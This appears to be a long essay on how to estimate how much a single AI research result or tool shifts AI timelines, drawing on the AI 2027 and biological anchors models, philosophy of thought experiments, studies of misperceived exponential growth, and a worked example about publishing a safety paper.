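Biological anchors gives a similar result. If computation grows fivefold a year, a 10% efficiency gain brings the forecast forward by about 18 or 19 days at the slow rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, and by about 13 days at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Cotra's slow rate may have put her median years too late, but it would have exaggerated this shift by less than a week.

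The first and last rows of the table have the same date, but the 5% gain shifts it by a very different amount in the last row, because the lead fades there, as in the earlier example with pn = 0.2. Both versions can match the same past trend, so a record of accurate dates would not show which one gives the right shift.

Errors in the date also matter much more for the tool, because it saves more time the longer the work lasts. Leaving out AI's contribution to research raises the estimate of the tool's effect from 14 days to 22. The error is larger if the research being evaluated works through the missing mechanism. Cotra's model had no link from better AI to faster AI research, so it would have shown no shift from a method that only made AI much better at running experiments. Because both runs omit the link, the difference between them excludes the effect the user wants to measure.

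Someone who runs the program twice without understanding it can also get the wrong shift. In the accelerating version, a user might enter the 5% gain by raising the starting horizon but leave the first doubling time at 4.5 months. The shift would then be 1.8 days instead of 10.1, although the default date would be unaffected. This is the problem titotal found with the nanosecond example.

These models also add noise by drawing their inputs at random thousands of times and reporting the median. If the simulated dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the medians of two separate batches of 10,000 runs would typically differ by about a month by chance, which would hide a ten-day shift. Running the model with and without the research on the same random inputs avoids this.

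### Publishing the least bad model

The AI 2027 forecasters defend their work by arguing that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is relying on a guess about how long lawyers will have work, even if she refuses to name a date. The forecasters think intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that a public model can improve because other people find its mistakes. They compare AI 2027 to military war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

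A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made a similar defense of biological anchors under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. The researcher called it the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches", and admitted that there is very little support for its premise that human inventions fall short of their natural counterparts by about the same amount in different fields. But most people in 2020 acted as if advanced AI was a long way off, and even a weak argument could reasonably change such a poorly informed view.

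Another commenter objected that the best available argument may still be a bad one. Working out a clear but probably wrong model in detail adds one unlikely possibility and shouldn't change the overall forecast much. The researcher mostly agreed with this logic but thought biological anchors had a moderate chance of being a good general framework. Yudkowsky thought saying "I don't know" was better than publishing a forecast built on false premises. Someone replied that his own remarks, including a half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, had also implied a date.

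titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but did object to presenting one as rigorous research and letting people base life decisions on it. A more complicated model can be worse, because each extra input is another guess and METR had only 11 results to test them against. titotal recommended plans that work under many possible futures. The forecasters largely agreed, but said that choosing such plans still requires some idea of which futures are likely.

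The way the AI Futures Project presented its forecast supports titotal's worry. The AI 2027 website showed a smooth curve of rising time horizons that neither of the two methods had produced. Members of the project then shared the curve with new METR results as weak evidence for their forecast. They later apologised for not using a real run of the model, and found that the curve also had a coding error. They thought the mistake had understated their case, because the new results would have looked more favourable beside a typical run, but readers had still been comparing the results with a curve that wasn't the model's forecast.

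The title of AI 2027 may have misled people. None of the main forecasters had 2027 as their overall median, though they considered it the most likely single year. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

A median such as November 2029 also looks more exact than it is. When Lifland first updated the time-horizon model in May 2025, his median was 2029, but his 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2052. An estimate of a shift can also look too precise. In the example above, readers could see which assumptions to question if the estimate were given as "3 to 15 days, depending mostly on the growth law and the doubling time" rather than "9.6 days".

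## What can an intuition pump establish, and how does it mislead?

An illustration without numbers can't give a false impression of precision, and for some purposes it doesn't need numbers. But it can also lead readers to believe something false, which a calculation would have prevented. Philosophers have argued about what imagined cases can prove, and psychologists have measured how people judge growth by eye.

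### What a story can prove

A story can most easily prove that something is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a classification by the philosopher Roy Sorensen, in which one type of thought experiment refutes a claim by describing a possible case that the claim rules out. One such case, however unusual, is enough to refute a claim that is meant to hold always.

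Some safety researchers defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities, so it must be good on balance. A critic can refute this as a general rule by describing just one possible project that advances alignment more than capabilities and still leaves the world worse off. The numbers in the example can be invented, as long as they are consistent. But the example doesn't show how many real projects are like that, which a researcher needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

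A story can also show the difference between two ideas that people had confused. In Judith Thomson's example, you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Many readers accept that the violinist has a right to life and still think you may disconnect. According to the encyclopedia, the story shows that a right to life differs from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. In arguments about AI, a story can similarly show the difference between hours of research and calendar years.

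The encyclopedia also notes that few people object to using thought experiments for teaching or illustration. A drawing takes a few seconds to look at, so it reaches people who would never open a spreadsheet, and any mistake in it spreads further than one in a spreadsheet would.

### Dennett's test

Dennett's method of varying the details came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, when the two were putting together their book *The Mind's I*. Hofstadter suggested treating a story as a device with many settings and advised readers to "turn all the knobs". *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a forum essay on Dennett's method, lists five settings that they varied in the Chinese Room:

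- what the system is made of
- how accurately it computes
- how big it is
- what kind of being is inside
- how fast that being works

They argued that altering any of these changes the intuition. If an intuition depends on details that should be irrelevant, those details probably produced it.

Even the wording of an intuition pump can matter. Hofstadter misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper", and Searle objected that this misrepresented his argument. In The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked how the two phrases could differ so dramatically. He later argued that if Searle was right, the complaint supported the criticism of his thought experiment, because readers ought to know when a thought experiment's success depends on such a small change.

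One of Dennett's own stories does much better when we change its details. A young child says "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett asks how much she has to know before she really believes it. Does she need to know that doctors cure people, or that some people only pretend to be doctors? The story suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and it still does if the father is an actuary or the speaker is an adult new to the subject.

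An intuition can pass the test and still be false, since two stories that support opposite conclusions can both pass. When that happens, Dennett asks whether either intuition predicts anything new or explains something puzzling, and he distrusts one that does neither. He also thinks a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismisses questions such as whether a cow's offspring that matched a shark atom for atom would be a shark.

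A story that fails can still be useful if people notice what is wrong with its assumptions. For example, commenters on Conjecture's graph worked out how large its "small" step was.

### Are thought experiments just arguments?

Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, argues that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. He holds that anything we learn from them about the world comes from their premises, some of which may be unstated, and that the picture only makes the argument more persuasive.

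One of his two main reasons is that knowledge of the world has to come from experience, so a thought experiment can only rework what people have already learned. The other is that he has never found a scientific thought experiment that he couldn't rewrite as an argument.

Thought experiments can go wrong, and some contradict each other, so readers need a way to tell good ones from bad. Norton thinks they can do this by checking the argument. In one of his examples, someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, so it exactly fits the slot left behind. The rod then flies towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of motion. In the plate's frame of reference, the rod has shrunk and passes through easily, but in the rod's frame, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod can't fit.

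They can't both be right, and a reader might conclude that moving objects don't really shrink. Norton writes the story out as a numbered argument, which makes the mistake easy to find. The mistake is to assume that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. If they are parallel from one, they are tilted relative to each other from the second, and the tilt lets the rod through.

Other philosophers think stories can do more than this. Tamar Gendler says that an argument can reveal a contradiction, but a thought experiment can also show which of our concepts to change. Norton replies that plain arguments have changed concepts too, as when Russell's paradox overturned early set theory.

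Another objection to the view that thought experiments are just arguments is that both sides of a dispute can use the same story. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that there are facts beyond the physical ones. In Dennett's version, someone shows her a blue banana instead, and she immediately knows it is a trick. If a thought experiment is just an argument, Jackson and Dennett have presented two different arguments and may be talking past each other. But if one thought experiment can correspond to several arguments, it is hard to see how it can be identical to any of them.

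Norton's practical advice is useful for timeline shifts whether or not his theory is right. Anyone can write down the premises behind a story and check them one at a time. The premises also show which details to vary in Dennett's test.

*Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* distinguishes thought experiments from mere analogies, such as Plato's cave, which resemble the subject only in some respect. The pendulum story about accelerating AI is such an analogy, so it supports a conclusion about AI only if AI development resembles a heavy pendulum in the relevant way. A story about AI research itself doesn't need that extra premise, though it may have others just as doubtful.

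### Soares's thousand years of research

In 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a toy model to argue against research that advances both alignment and capabilities. He imagined that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 are serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. They form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed up any chunk.

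If AGI is 26 years away, four people can start the long chunks now and finish with a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 years of the parallel work but makes AGI arrive two years sooner, the long chunks will still need another year of work when AGI arrives. Soares called this "a death sentence".

The toy model works as a counterexample. The project does 90% of the alignment research and still makes the outcome worse, so the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress is not enough to determine whether a project is good. Soares wanted to show more than this. He said his real view was more complicated than the toy model, but that he did expect serial time to be a key resource.

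We can apply Dennett's test by changing one or two numbers at a time. Soares didn't say how many people would do the parallel work, so the first row below uses 36, the fewest people who could finish it in 26 years.

| What changes | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything finished | Serial work 1 year short |
| AGI is 40 years away | Everything finished | Everything finished |
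| AGI is 40 years away, and 10 people do the parallel work | 500 person-years short | Everything finished |
| AGI is 20 years away | Serial work 5 years short | Serial work 7 years short |
| The long chunks take 15 years | Everything finished | Everything finished |
| The project costs six months instead of two years | Everything finished | Everything finished |

Under every change, it remains true that extra people can't make up for missing calendar time in truly serial work. But the project causes that work to fail only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI would arrive earlier, the work fails anyway, and if it would arrive later, the work still has enough time. In the third row, the project saves a field that would otherwise have failed.

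The two-year shift also matters a great deal, and it is much larger than nearly every estimate for a single piece of safety research. Even the critic who blamed ChatGPT for a large shift estimated it at 16 weeks at most.

The sharp boundary also disappears if we are uncertain when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years. There is a 4% chance that it would have arrived in the critical two-year window, so the project's two-year shift turns success into failure 4% of the time. A one-week shift does so about 0.04% of the time. The harm is now proportional to the shift, so we have to estimate the shift before deciding whether the project is worth doing.

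A commenter wrote to Soares, "I kind of want you to get quantitative here?" The commenter argued that nearly everything people do affects timelines somewhat, and that other effects are often more important. The commenter cared more about the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping existing systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that period.

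In the version with an even spread over 50 years, if finishing the serial work decides everything, each year of acceleration removes 2% of that value. One doubling would then be worth a shift of three to six months, so a project that achieved a doubling with only one week of acceleration would be well worth doing. But one reply asked why research by people who care about alignment would lengthen the period at all, since it might bring the end forward as much as the beginning. The toy model leaves out that effect, so both sides would need to defend their estimate of it.

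The length of the serial work is just as uncertain. Soares pointed to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry, which he thought needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thought that fields often need a new generation of researchers who were trained on the flawed concepts but are young enough to replace them. One commenter replied that all of these examples were theoretical and that mathematics is unusually serial, while engineering can speed up a lot when more people work on it, as it does in wars. Someone answered that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Neither side had measured how long such work takes, and the conclusion changes if it takes 15 years instead of 25.

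The model also had mixed success as an explanation. The forum's editors praised the post for spelling out a consideration they had not seen before when they chose it for wider attention. But another reader was "quite confused" by the numbers, and someone asked what "serial time" meant.

### Does building AI have serial parts too?

Soares's model divides alignment research into serial and parallel work but simply assumes a date for AGI. A commenter asked what would happen if building AGI also had serial parts. If those parts determine the date, a safety researcher who speeds up only the parallel parts of capabilities research hardly changes that date.

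Suppose building AGI requires a chain of steps that takes 26 years, and all the parallel work will be finished earlier. Speeding up the parallel work then has no effect on when AGI arrives. A method that makes every step in the chain 1% shorter brings AGI forward by about three months. But if the chain takes only ten years, and the parallel work would take 26 years with the present number of researchers, speeding up the parallel work brings AGI forward.

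The commenter guessed that Soares thought building AGI needed few or no serial years. If AGI does need so few, Soares's warning is much stronger, because adding people can then speed up capabilities research but not alignment research.

There is some reason to expect that some AI research has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, and argues that forecasters also need to know how quickly people learn to use more research effort in parallel. The forum version points out that nobody could try every possible model at the same time. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Researchers have to learn from some experiments before choosing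 the next ones, and each training run takes time.

This shows that some AI research is serial. It doesn't show that the serial work sets the date, and neither Soares nor the commenter estimated how long that work takes. But Soares wrote the story to draw attention to a missing variable, and the commenter found that the story left one out too. Conjecture's graph had a similar effect, since most of the useful arguments about it came from the people who replied. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom calls thought experiments "argument pumps" in the subtitle of *Intuitions in Science*, and the name fits both cases quite well.

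### How badly do people extrapolate growth?

Conjecture defended its graph by saying that people forget about compounding, and psychologists have good evidence that they do. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years, with values such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same growth rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value.

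*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises a model of these errors. If a series grows as exp(bx), people continue it roughly as if it grew as exp(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. They notice the growth but usually project it at less than a fifth of the true rate. With β at 0.2, someone who sees the pollution series would guess about 400 for the final year. Showing people more data points didn't help.

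In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people made much smaller extrapolation errors when the series was inverted so that it fell instead of rising, whether they saw numbers or graphs. About a quarter of those who saw numbers gave answers that matched the mathematical rule. AI researchers can likewise describe progress either as rising capability or as a fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of capability. The experiment suggests that readers would extrapolate the fall in computation better.

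The type of graph also matters. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend the trend in scatterplots. They varied the trend (linear or exponential), the vertical axis (linear or logarithmic), the amount of noise in the data, and how people answered (by pointing or by giving a number). People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. A logarithmic axis reduced the error.

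People also seem to be poor judges of when they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, measured how much participants would pay for help with the arithmetic. The amount had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers. So a person's feeling that a growth problem is simple enough to judge by eye is weak evidence that it is.

All of these experiments treat continued exponential growth as the right answer, but many real quantities grow exponentially only for a while. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that an S-shaped curve may be a better model in the long run. Someone who guesses far below 22,000 for the pollution index has misjudged the series but might be making a sensible prediction about pollution.

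### Correcting one error and causing another

These experiments support the view that people underestimate how far apart two growing curves will end up, but not that they underestimate timeline shifts. The simplest reading of the results implies that people overestimate those shifts.

Suppose capability doubles every year, but someone with the bias described above, with β at 0.2, thinks it grows by about 15% a year. Over ten years capability grows 1,024-fold, but she expects it to grow only fourfold. If a research result gives an early gain of 10%, she will greatly underestimate the gap in capability it leaves at the end. A picture of compounding would correct her mistake.

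Now suppose she estimates how much time the result saves. A 10% gain saves about 50 days at the true growth rate, but about eight months at the 15% a year she assumes. She thinks the field would need five times as long as it really would to make the same progress without the result, so she overestimates the shift by the same factor.

Her error about research tools is equally large. She thinks a 1,024-fold increase will take 50 years, when it will really take ten. She would therefore expect a tool that makes all research 1% faster to save six months, when it would save five weeks. Her bias makes her overestimate both how far away advanced AI is and how much closer each advance brings it.

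A picture of compounding on an ordinary scale therefore corrects her mistake about capability but may worsen her mistake about time, because she sees the gap in capability widen and can easily conclude, wrongly, that the lead in time widens too. A logarithmic axis would correct that impression, but it also makes a doubling look small. On a graph that covers a 1,024-fold increase, a doubling takes up only a tenth of the height, so a reader could underestimate how much it changes what AI can do.

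The factor of five is a prediction, because all of these experiments asked people for a future value, and people may use some other method to estimate how much time an advance saves. Psychologists could test it with a fairly simple experiment in which they show people two growing series, one with a small head start. They could ask half of the participants how far apart the series will be after ten years, and the other half how much sooner the leading series will reach a given level. If the prediction is right, answers to the first question would be too low and answers to the second too high.

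### Asking AI researchers directly

AI researchers know the field, so they might be able to judge counterfactuals about AI progress without a model. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) included such a question in their autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of one input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been.

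The inputs were researchers' effort, the falling cost of computation, work on training data, funding, and algorithmic progress. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have reduced progress most, while halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least. They thought every input had mattered a good deal, but individual answers varied widely for each one.

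Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% for funding means that AI would not have improved at all in ten years with half the money, which is very hard to believe. Grace and colleagues suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. Some might have given the share of progress that remained instead of the share lost.

"Half as much" is ambiguous for algorithms in particular. Suppose capability follows effective compute, with algorithms improving 2.7-fold a year and training computation growing fivefold. Over ten years, algorithms improve about 20,000-fold. If half as much progress means a 10,000-fold improvement, the field loses about eight months of algorithmic progress, which is less than 3% of the decade's total progress from algorithms and computation combined. If it means half as much on a logarithmic scale, algorithms improve about 140-fold,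 and the loss is about 19%. The survey specified a logarithmic scale for the cost of computation, but not for the other inputs. Two researchers with the same views about AI could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of seven.

Forecasts in other parts of the survey do badly on Dennett's test, since a change in wording can move them by decades. Respondents who estimated the probability of human-level AI by given years implied an even chance within 34 years, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities implied 17 years. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

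The survey's question about halved inputs would be more informative with a worked example and a consistency check. For the check, researchers could also estimate the effect of losing a tenth or a quarter of an input. Someone who thinks losing a quarter would have slowed progress more than losing half has probably misread one of the questions.

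## When is it worth writing the equations down?

People who estimate a timeline shift without equations are still using a model. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running a mental model, with unwritten assumptions that haven't been checked for consistency. When such people asked whether he could validate his model, he liked to ask whether they could validate theirs. An explicit model is worth the effort only if it does something a mental one can't.

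A quantitative model of timeline shifts could show whether a claim follows from its assumptions, show which input matters most, or predict the size of the shift. These uses require very different amounts of knowledge about what drives AI progress.

### Three uses for a model

Checking a claim against its own assumptions requires almost no such knowledge, because the person making the claim supplies the premises. Suppose someone says that a 10% gain in training efficiency will bring AGI a year closer, but also believes that capability follows effective compute, which grows fifteenfold a year. At that rate, the gain would save only about 13 days, so the two beliefs can't both be true.

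*Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) defends the same use of mathematics in evolutionary biology, arguing that proof-of-concept models test the logic of hypotheses stated only in words and uncover hidden assumptions. A claim that passes the test can still be false, because its premises may be wrong.

Finding the most important input takes more knowledge. The modeller has to know what the inputs are, roughly how they combine, and a plausible range for each. Epstein recommends varying the inputs over wide ranges to see which uncertainties matter and where the result crosses an important threshold. He doesn't see how anyone could do that with a model in their head. But the method can't reveal an input that the modeller left out. Nobody could have learned from the biological anchors model that AI's help with research was important, because the model didn't include it.

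Predicting the size of the shift is the most demanding use of equations. Even a good mechanism may not be enough. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when and where the next one will happen. A formula fitted to many past cases can predict well even when nobody knows why it works, but there are no past timeline shifts to fit one to, so a predicted shift can be no better than the untested mechanism behind it.

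### How well do simple formulas predict?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared formulas with the judgement of trained experts, and the formulas usually predicted better. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even very crude formulas can do this. In one example, from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, he put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college on a common scale and added them with equal weight. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though he could compare those for only 23 of the 111 students.

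In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal at the time. They scored several features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own scores did. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find.

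*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports close to 140 comparisons of experts with formulas, very few of which favoured the experts. In one, bank loan officers predicting bankruptcy were correct for 74% of firms, compared with 82% for a formula. In another, parole interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to which prisoners failed on parole. A formula using three facts about each prisoner did better, but its correlation was still only 0.22, so a formula can beat experts and still predict poorly.

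The exceptions were mostly in medicine. In two of them, the doctors had seen the patients in person while the formula used only coded data, so the doctors may have done better because they had more information. A newer version of one of those formulas later outperformed doctors' judgement.

More complicated formulas don't seem to help much. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviews 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 with numerical results, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. The review counts a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. That makes the result harder to apply, because a method could be simple for one client and complex for another. Green and Armstrong also rated the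 methods' complexity themselves, and their review doesn't cover machine-learning methods developed since 2015.

All these fields provide repeated feedback. A parole board can find out within a year who has broken the rules, and a bank eventually learns which firms went bankrupt. Researchers can then fit a formula to past cases, test it on new ones and correct it. Dawes and colleagues consider this a major advantage of formulas, since experts often never learn how their predictions turned out. But a formula for timeline shifts would get no more feedback than an expert does, so the record of formulas in other fields is weak evidence that this one would give the right number of days.

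The finding that experts combine information badly may still apply. Dawes suggests using equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which features matter and in which direction. A laboratory could do this to decide which papers to examine more closely before publication. Reviewers could score each paper on the size of the gain, the chance that leading developers would adopt it, and how long others would take to find it, then add up the scores. The totals would rank the papers without a theory of AI progress, but they would not show whether the top paper shifts timelines by an hour or a month.

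### What a formula leaves out

One argument for relying on judgement is that it can use information the equations leave out. An experienced researcher may have a bad feeling about a paper because of a conversation with a rival or the mood among investors, and a three-factor calculation has no factor for either.

The best-known argument along these lines is the charity evaluator GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In sequence thinking, a person combines all considerations in a single chain of reasoning and accepts whatever it implies. In cluster thinking, the person looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any uncertain one. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another then gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

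Karnofsky worries mainly that one badly wrong probability can ruin a long chain of estimates. He mentions an argument for having one's body frozen after death that depends on ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50% to 80%. If all ten are at 65% and independent, the chance that all are true is about 1.3%. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in five million. He thinks such errors tend to make unusual plans look better than they are, because people forget conditions that have to hold.

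Estimates of timeline shifts can be too high or too low, so a safety margin in one direction is not enough. People will overestimate the shift if they forget that other laboratories might find the same method, and underestimate it if they forget that a result may attract investors.

Several rough arguments protect against a mistaken assumption in one of them only if the others don't share it. Suppose a researcher asks four colleagues about a method, and they all say that it is obvious and that others will find it within months. If the four have been discussing it together for a year, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. Writing down their arguments would help reveal that all four depend on the same guess.

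Karnofsky wanted both kinds of thinking. He considered explicit chains of reasoning better for discussion, reflection and finding new ideas, and weighing several perspectives better for making the final choice. He thought GiveWell's calculations of how much good charities do per dollar had probably helped more by raising new questions than by ranking the charities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has given similar advice. His *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) warns against making up probabilities, calculating with them and taking the result as a final belief. LessWrong's *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut* describes his alternative, which is to put numbers on everything relevant, do the calculation, then throw it away and decide by feel. Working with numbers makes people consider every factor and may expose contradictions. In his example, someone choosing an apartment adds up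 the rent and the cost of commuting, but ignores the total if it favors an apartment that feels wrong.

LessWrong traces this procedure to a letter that the economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1906, but his version was stricter. He used mathematics as shorthand, translated the result into English, looked for important examples in real life, and then burned the mathematics. If he couldn't find examples, he burned the English too. When he could, he was left with an argument that other people could criticise, unlike a gut feeling.

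There is also some evidence against deciding by feel after doing the calculation. Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which people were shown a formula's prediction and could try to improve on it, but did worse than the formula. In one, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award, and were told that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Only a few studies had tested this, and in those the rule had a known success rate. Calculations of timeline shifts have no known success rate, so there is more reason to overrule them.

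When a calculation and a strong intuition disagree, looking for the reason is usually better than discarding either. Dawes and colleagues recommend that people "use their heads to improve their models". If 13 days feels far too short because a paper might start a race between companies, the researcher can add the race as a separate effect and ask how large it would have to be to account for the intuition. If the answer is implausibly large, the intuition was probably wrong.

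Numbers can also persuade people more than they should. According to Green and Armstrong, two researchers asked 90 economists to interpret standard statistical summaries, and about two-thirds of the answers were substantively wrong. Green and Armstrong also suggest that clients may find a method reassuring because they can't understand it. Experts may prefer complexity too. In *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, Armstrong (1978) surveyed 21 econometrics specialists, and 72% agreed that more complex methods give more accurate forecasts. It took outside critics with technical skills to find several of the mistakes in the AI 2027 model, but most readers can check a short calculation themselves.

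### A paper that saves 10%

As an invented example, suppose a safety team has found a training method that improves efficiency by 10%. The field has 10,000 researchers, and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The team wants to know how much publishing the method would shift timelines.

One estimate assumes that nobody else would ever find the method. The earlier formula for days saved then gives ln 1.1/ln 15 years, or about 13 days. Another assumes that other researchers would produce the same method anyway, and that the paper only saves them the work. If that work takes 10 researcher-years, the paper saves a thousandth of the work the field does in a year, or about 9 hours of the field's time.

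These answers differ by a factor of about 35, though the arithmetic in both is correct. In 13 days, 10,000 researchers do about 350 researcher-years of work. The first estimate counts all the progress the field makes in that time, while the second counts only the 10 researcher-years that others would spend on this method. The estimates differ because the method yields about 35 times as much progress per researcher-year as the field's average work, which includes many projects that fail.

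The two estimates describe different worlds without the paper, and the team doesn't know which is right. Let p be the chance that nobody else would have found the method before AI arrives. The expected shift is then roughly

p × 13 days + (1 − p) × 9 hours

Even a small p makes the first term important. When p is 3%, the two terms are about equal. When p is 20%, the first contributes about 2.6 days and the second only 7 hours.

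Adoption multiplies the whole sum, because publication changes the date only if the leading developer uses the method and didn't already have it. The effect of any extra investment is added separately. If research input triples every year, a paper that permanently raised it by 0.1% would add at most about 8 hours to the shift. To add 13 days, the paper would have to raise the whole field's research input by nearly 4%, which seems far too much for a paper about a 10% saving.

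For a starting estimate, suppose AI is five years away, others would take three years on average to find the method, and their chance of finding it is the same every month. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the leading developer would adopt the method and doesn't already have it, and that the paper attracts no extra investment. The expected shift is then 1.4 days. The table changes one input at a time:

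| Input | Range | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average time others would take | 1 to 10 years | 0.2 to 4.0 days |
| Time until AI arrives | 10 to 2 years | 0.4 to 3.4 days |
| Chance that publication gives the leading developer something new that it uses | 20% to 90% | 0.5 to 2.5 days |
| Efficiency gain in full-size training runs | 5% to 15% | 0.8 to 1.9 days |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 50-fold to 8-fold | 1.0 to 1.7 days |
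| Work the paper saves others | 3 to 30 researcher-years | 1.3 to 1.7 days |
| Lasting increase in research input | None to 0.1% | 1.4 to 1.7 days |

The ranges are guesses too, and a wider one could change the order. If the paper could raise research input by several percent, investment would move to the top.

The team should first study how long others would take to find the method. The time until AI arrives matters nearly as much, but only because it determines how long others have to find it. Many people already forecast that date, and another week of reading is unlikely to narrow the estimate much. GiveWell complains that explicit models often draw attention to inputs like this, which dominate the result but are very hard to learn about.

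A week would be better spent estimating how soon others would rediscover the method. The team could look up similar past methods and record how long other groups took to publish an equivalent. It could also consider whether the method is an obvious next step or depends on an unusual idea. Asking rival laboratories directly would be more informative, but might give the method away. Past records are also biased, because groups often stop working on a method once someone else has published it.

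### Does the answer change the decision?

Before studying anything, the team should work out what it would do with the answer. To do that, it needs to compare the harm from the shift with the benefit to safety. Suppose it accepts Christiano's guess that getting AI a month sooner does ten times as much harm as a month of the safety community's work does good, and that this community has 100 researchers. Getting AI a day sooner would then cancel out the benefit of ten days of work by 100 people, or about 2.7 person-years of safety research.

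The starting estimate of 1.4 days would mean losing about 3.7 person-years of safety research, and even the full 13 days would mean losing about 35. If the team thinks the paper is worth 50 person-years of safety research, it can publish without studying rediscovery, as long as it has ruled out a large effect on investment.

If the paper is worth five person-years, the decision does depend on how long others would take to rediscover the result. The harm from publishing is about 0.6 person-years if they would take one year on average, and about 11 if they would take ten. It equals the benefit at a little under four years. The team therefore needs to judge only whether others would probably take more or less than four years, and doesn't need an accurate number of days. That judgment is still hard, but people in the field can discuss it.

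This threshold depends on Christiano's factor of ten, which is a value judgement as well as a guess. If the team thinks that a month of lost time is only as bad as a month of safety work is good, even losing the full 13 days is equivalent to losing less than four person-years, and the paper is worth publishing however long others would take. Two members of the team could agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about publication, and more research on AI progress wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

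### Arithmetic, simulation or illustration?

A few lines of arithmetic are usually the best way to judge a single paper or tool. They take minutes, and anyone who disagrees can change a number. They are especially useful for finding an upper limit, which requires fewer inputs than a best estimate. The 13-day limit above depends only on the size of the gain and the field's growth rate, as long as the paper doesn't attract money or redirect the field.

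A full simulation makes sense when the effects feed into one another and nobody can follow them by hand. One example is a method that makes AI better at AI research, because its effect depends on how quickly other improvements strengthen the same feedback loop. Another is a policy that slows the growth of computing power for many years, because it affects training, experiments and investment together. Here the simulation may show that the size of the effect, or even its direction, depends on an input that nobody has measured, but researchers would still have to measure that input separately.

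Building a model also takes time. A simulation that takes two people six months uses one person-year, a fifth of the value of the paper in the example. That is too much for one decision about publication, but could be reasonable for a funder that makes hundreds of similar decisions. The funder should also understand the model it uses. Green and Armstrong propose asking the people who will use a forecast to explain the method and how its parts fit together. Armstrong once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid a lot for a model of its advertising, and none of them could explain how it worked, although the vendor had provided courses.

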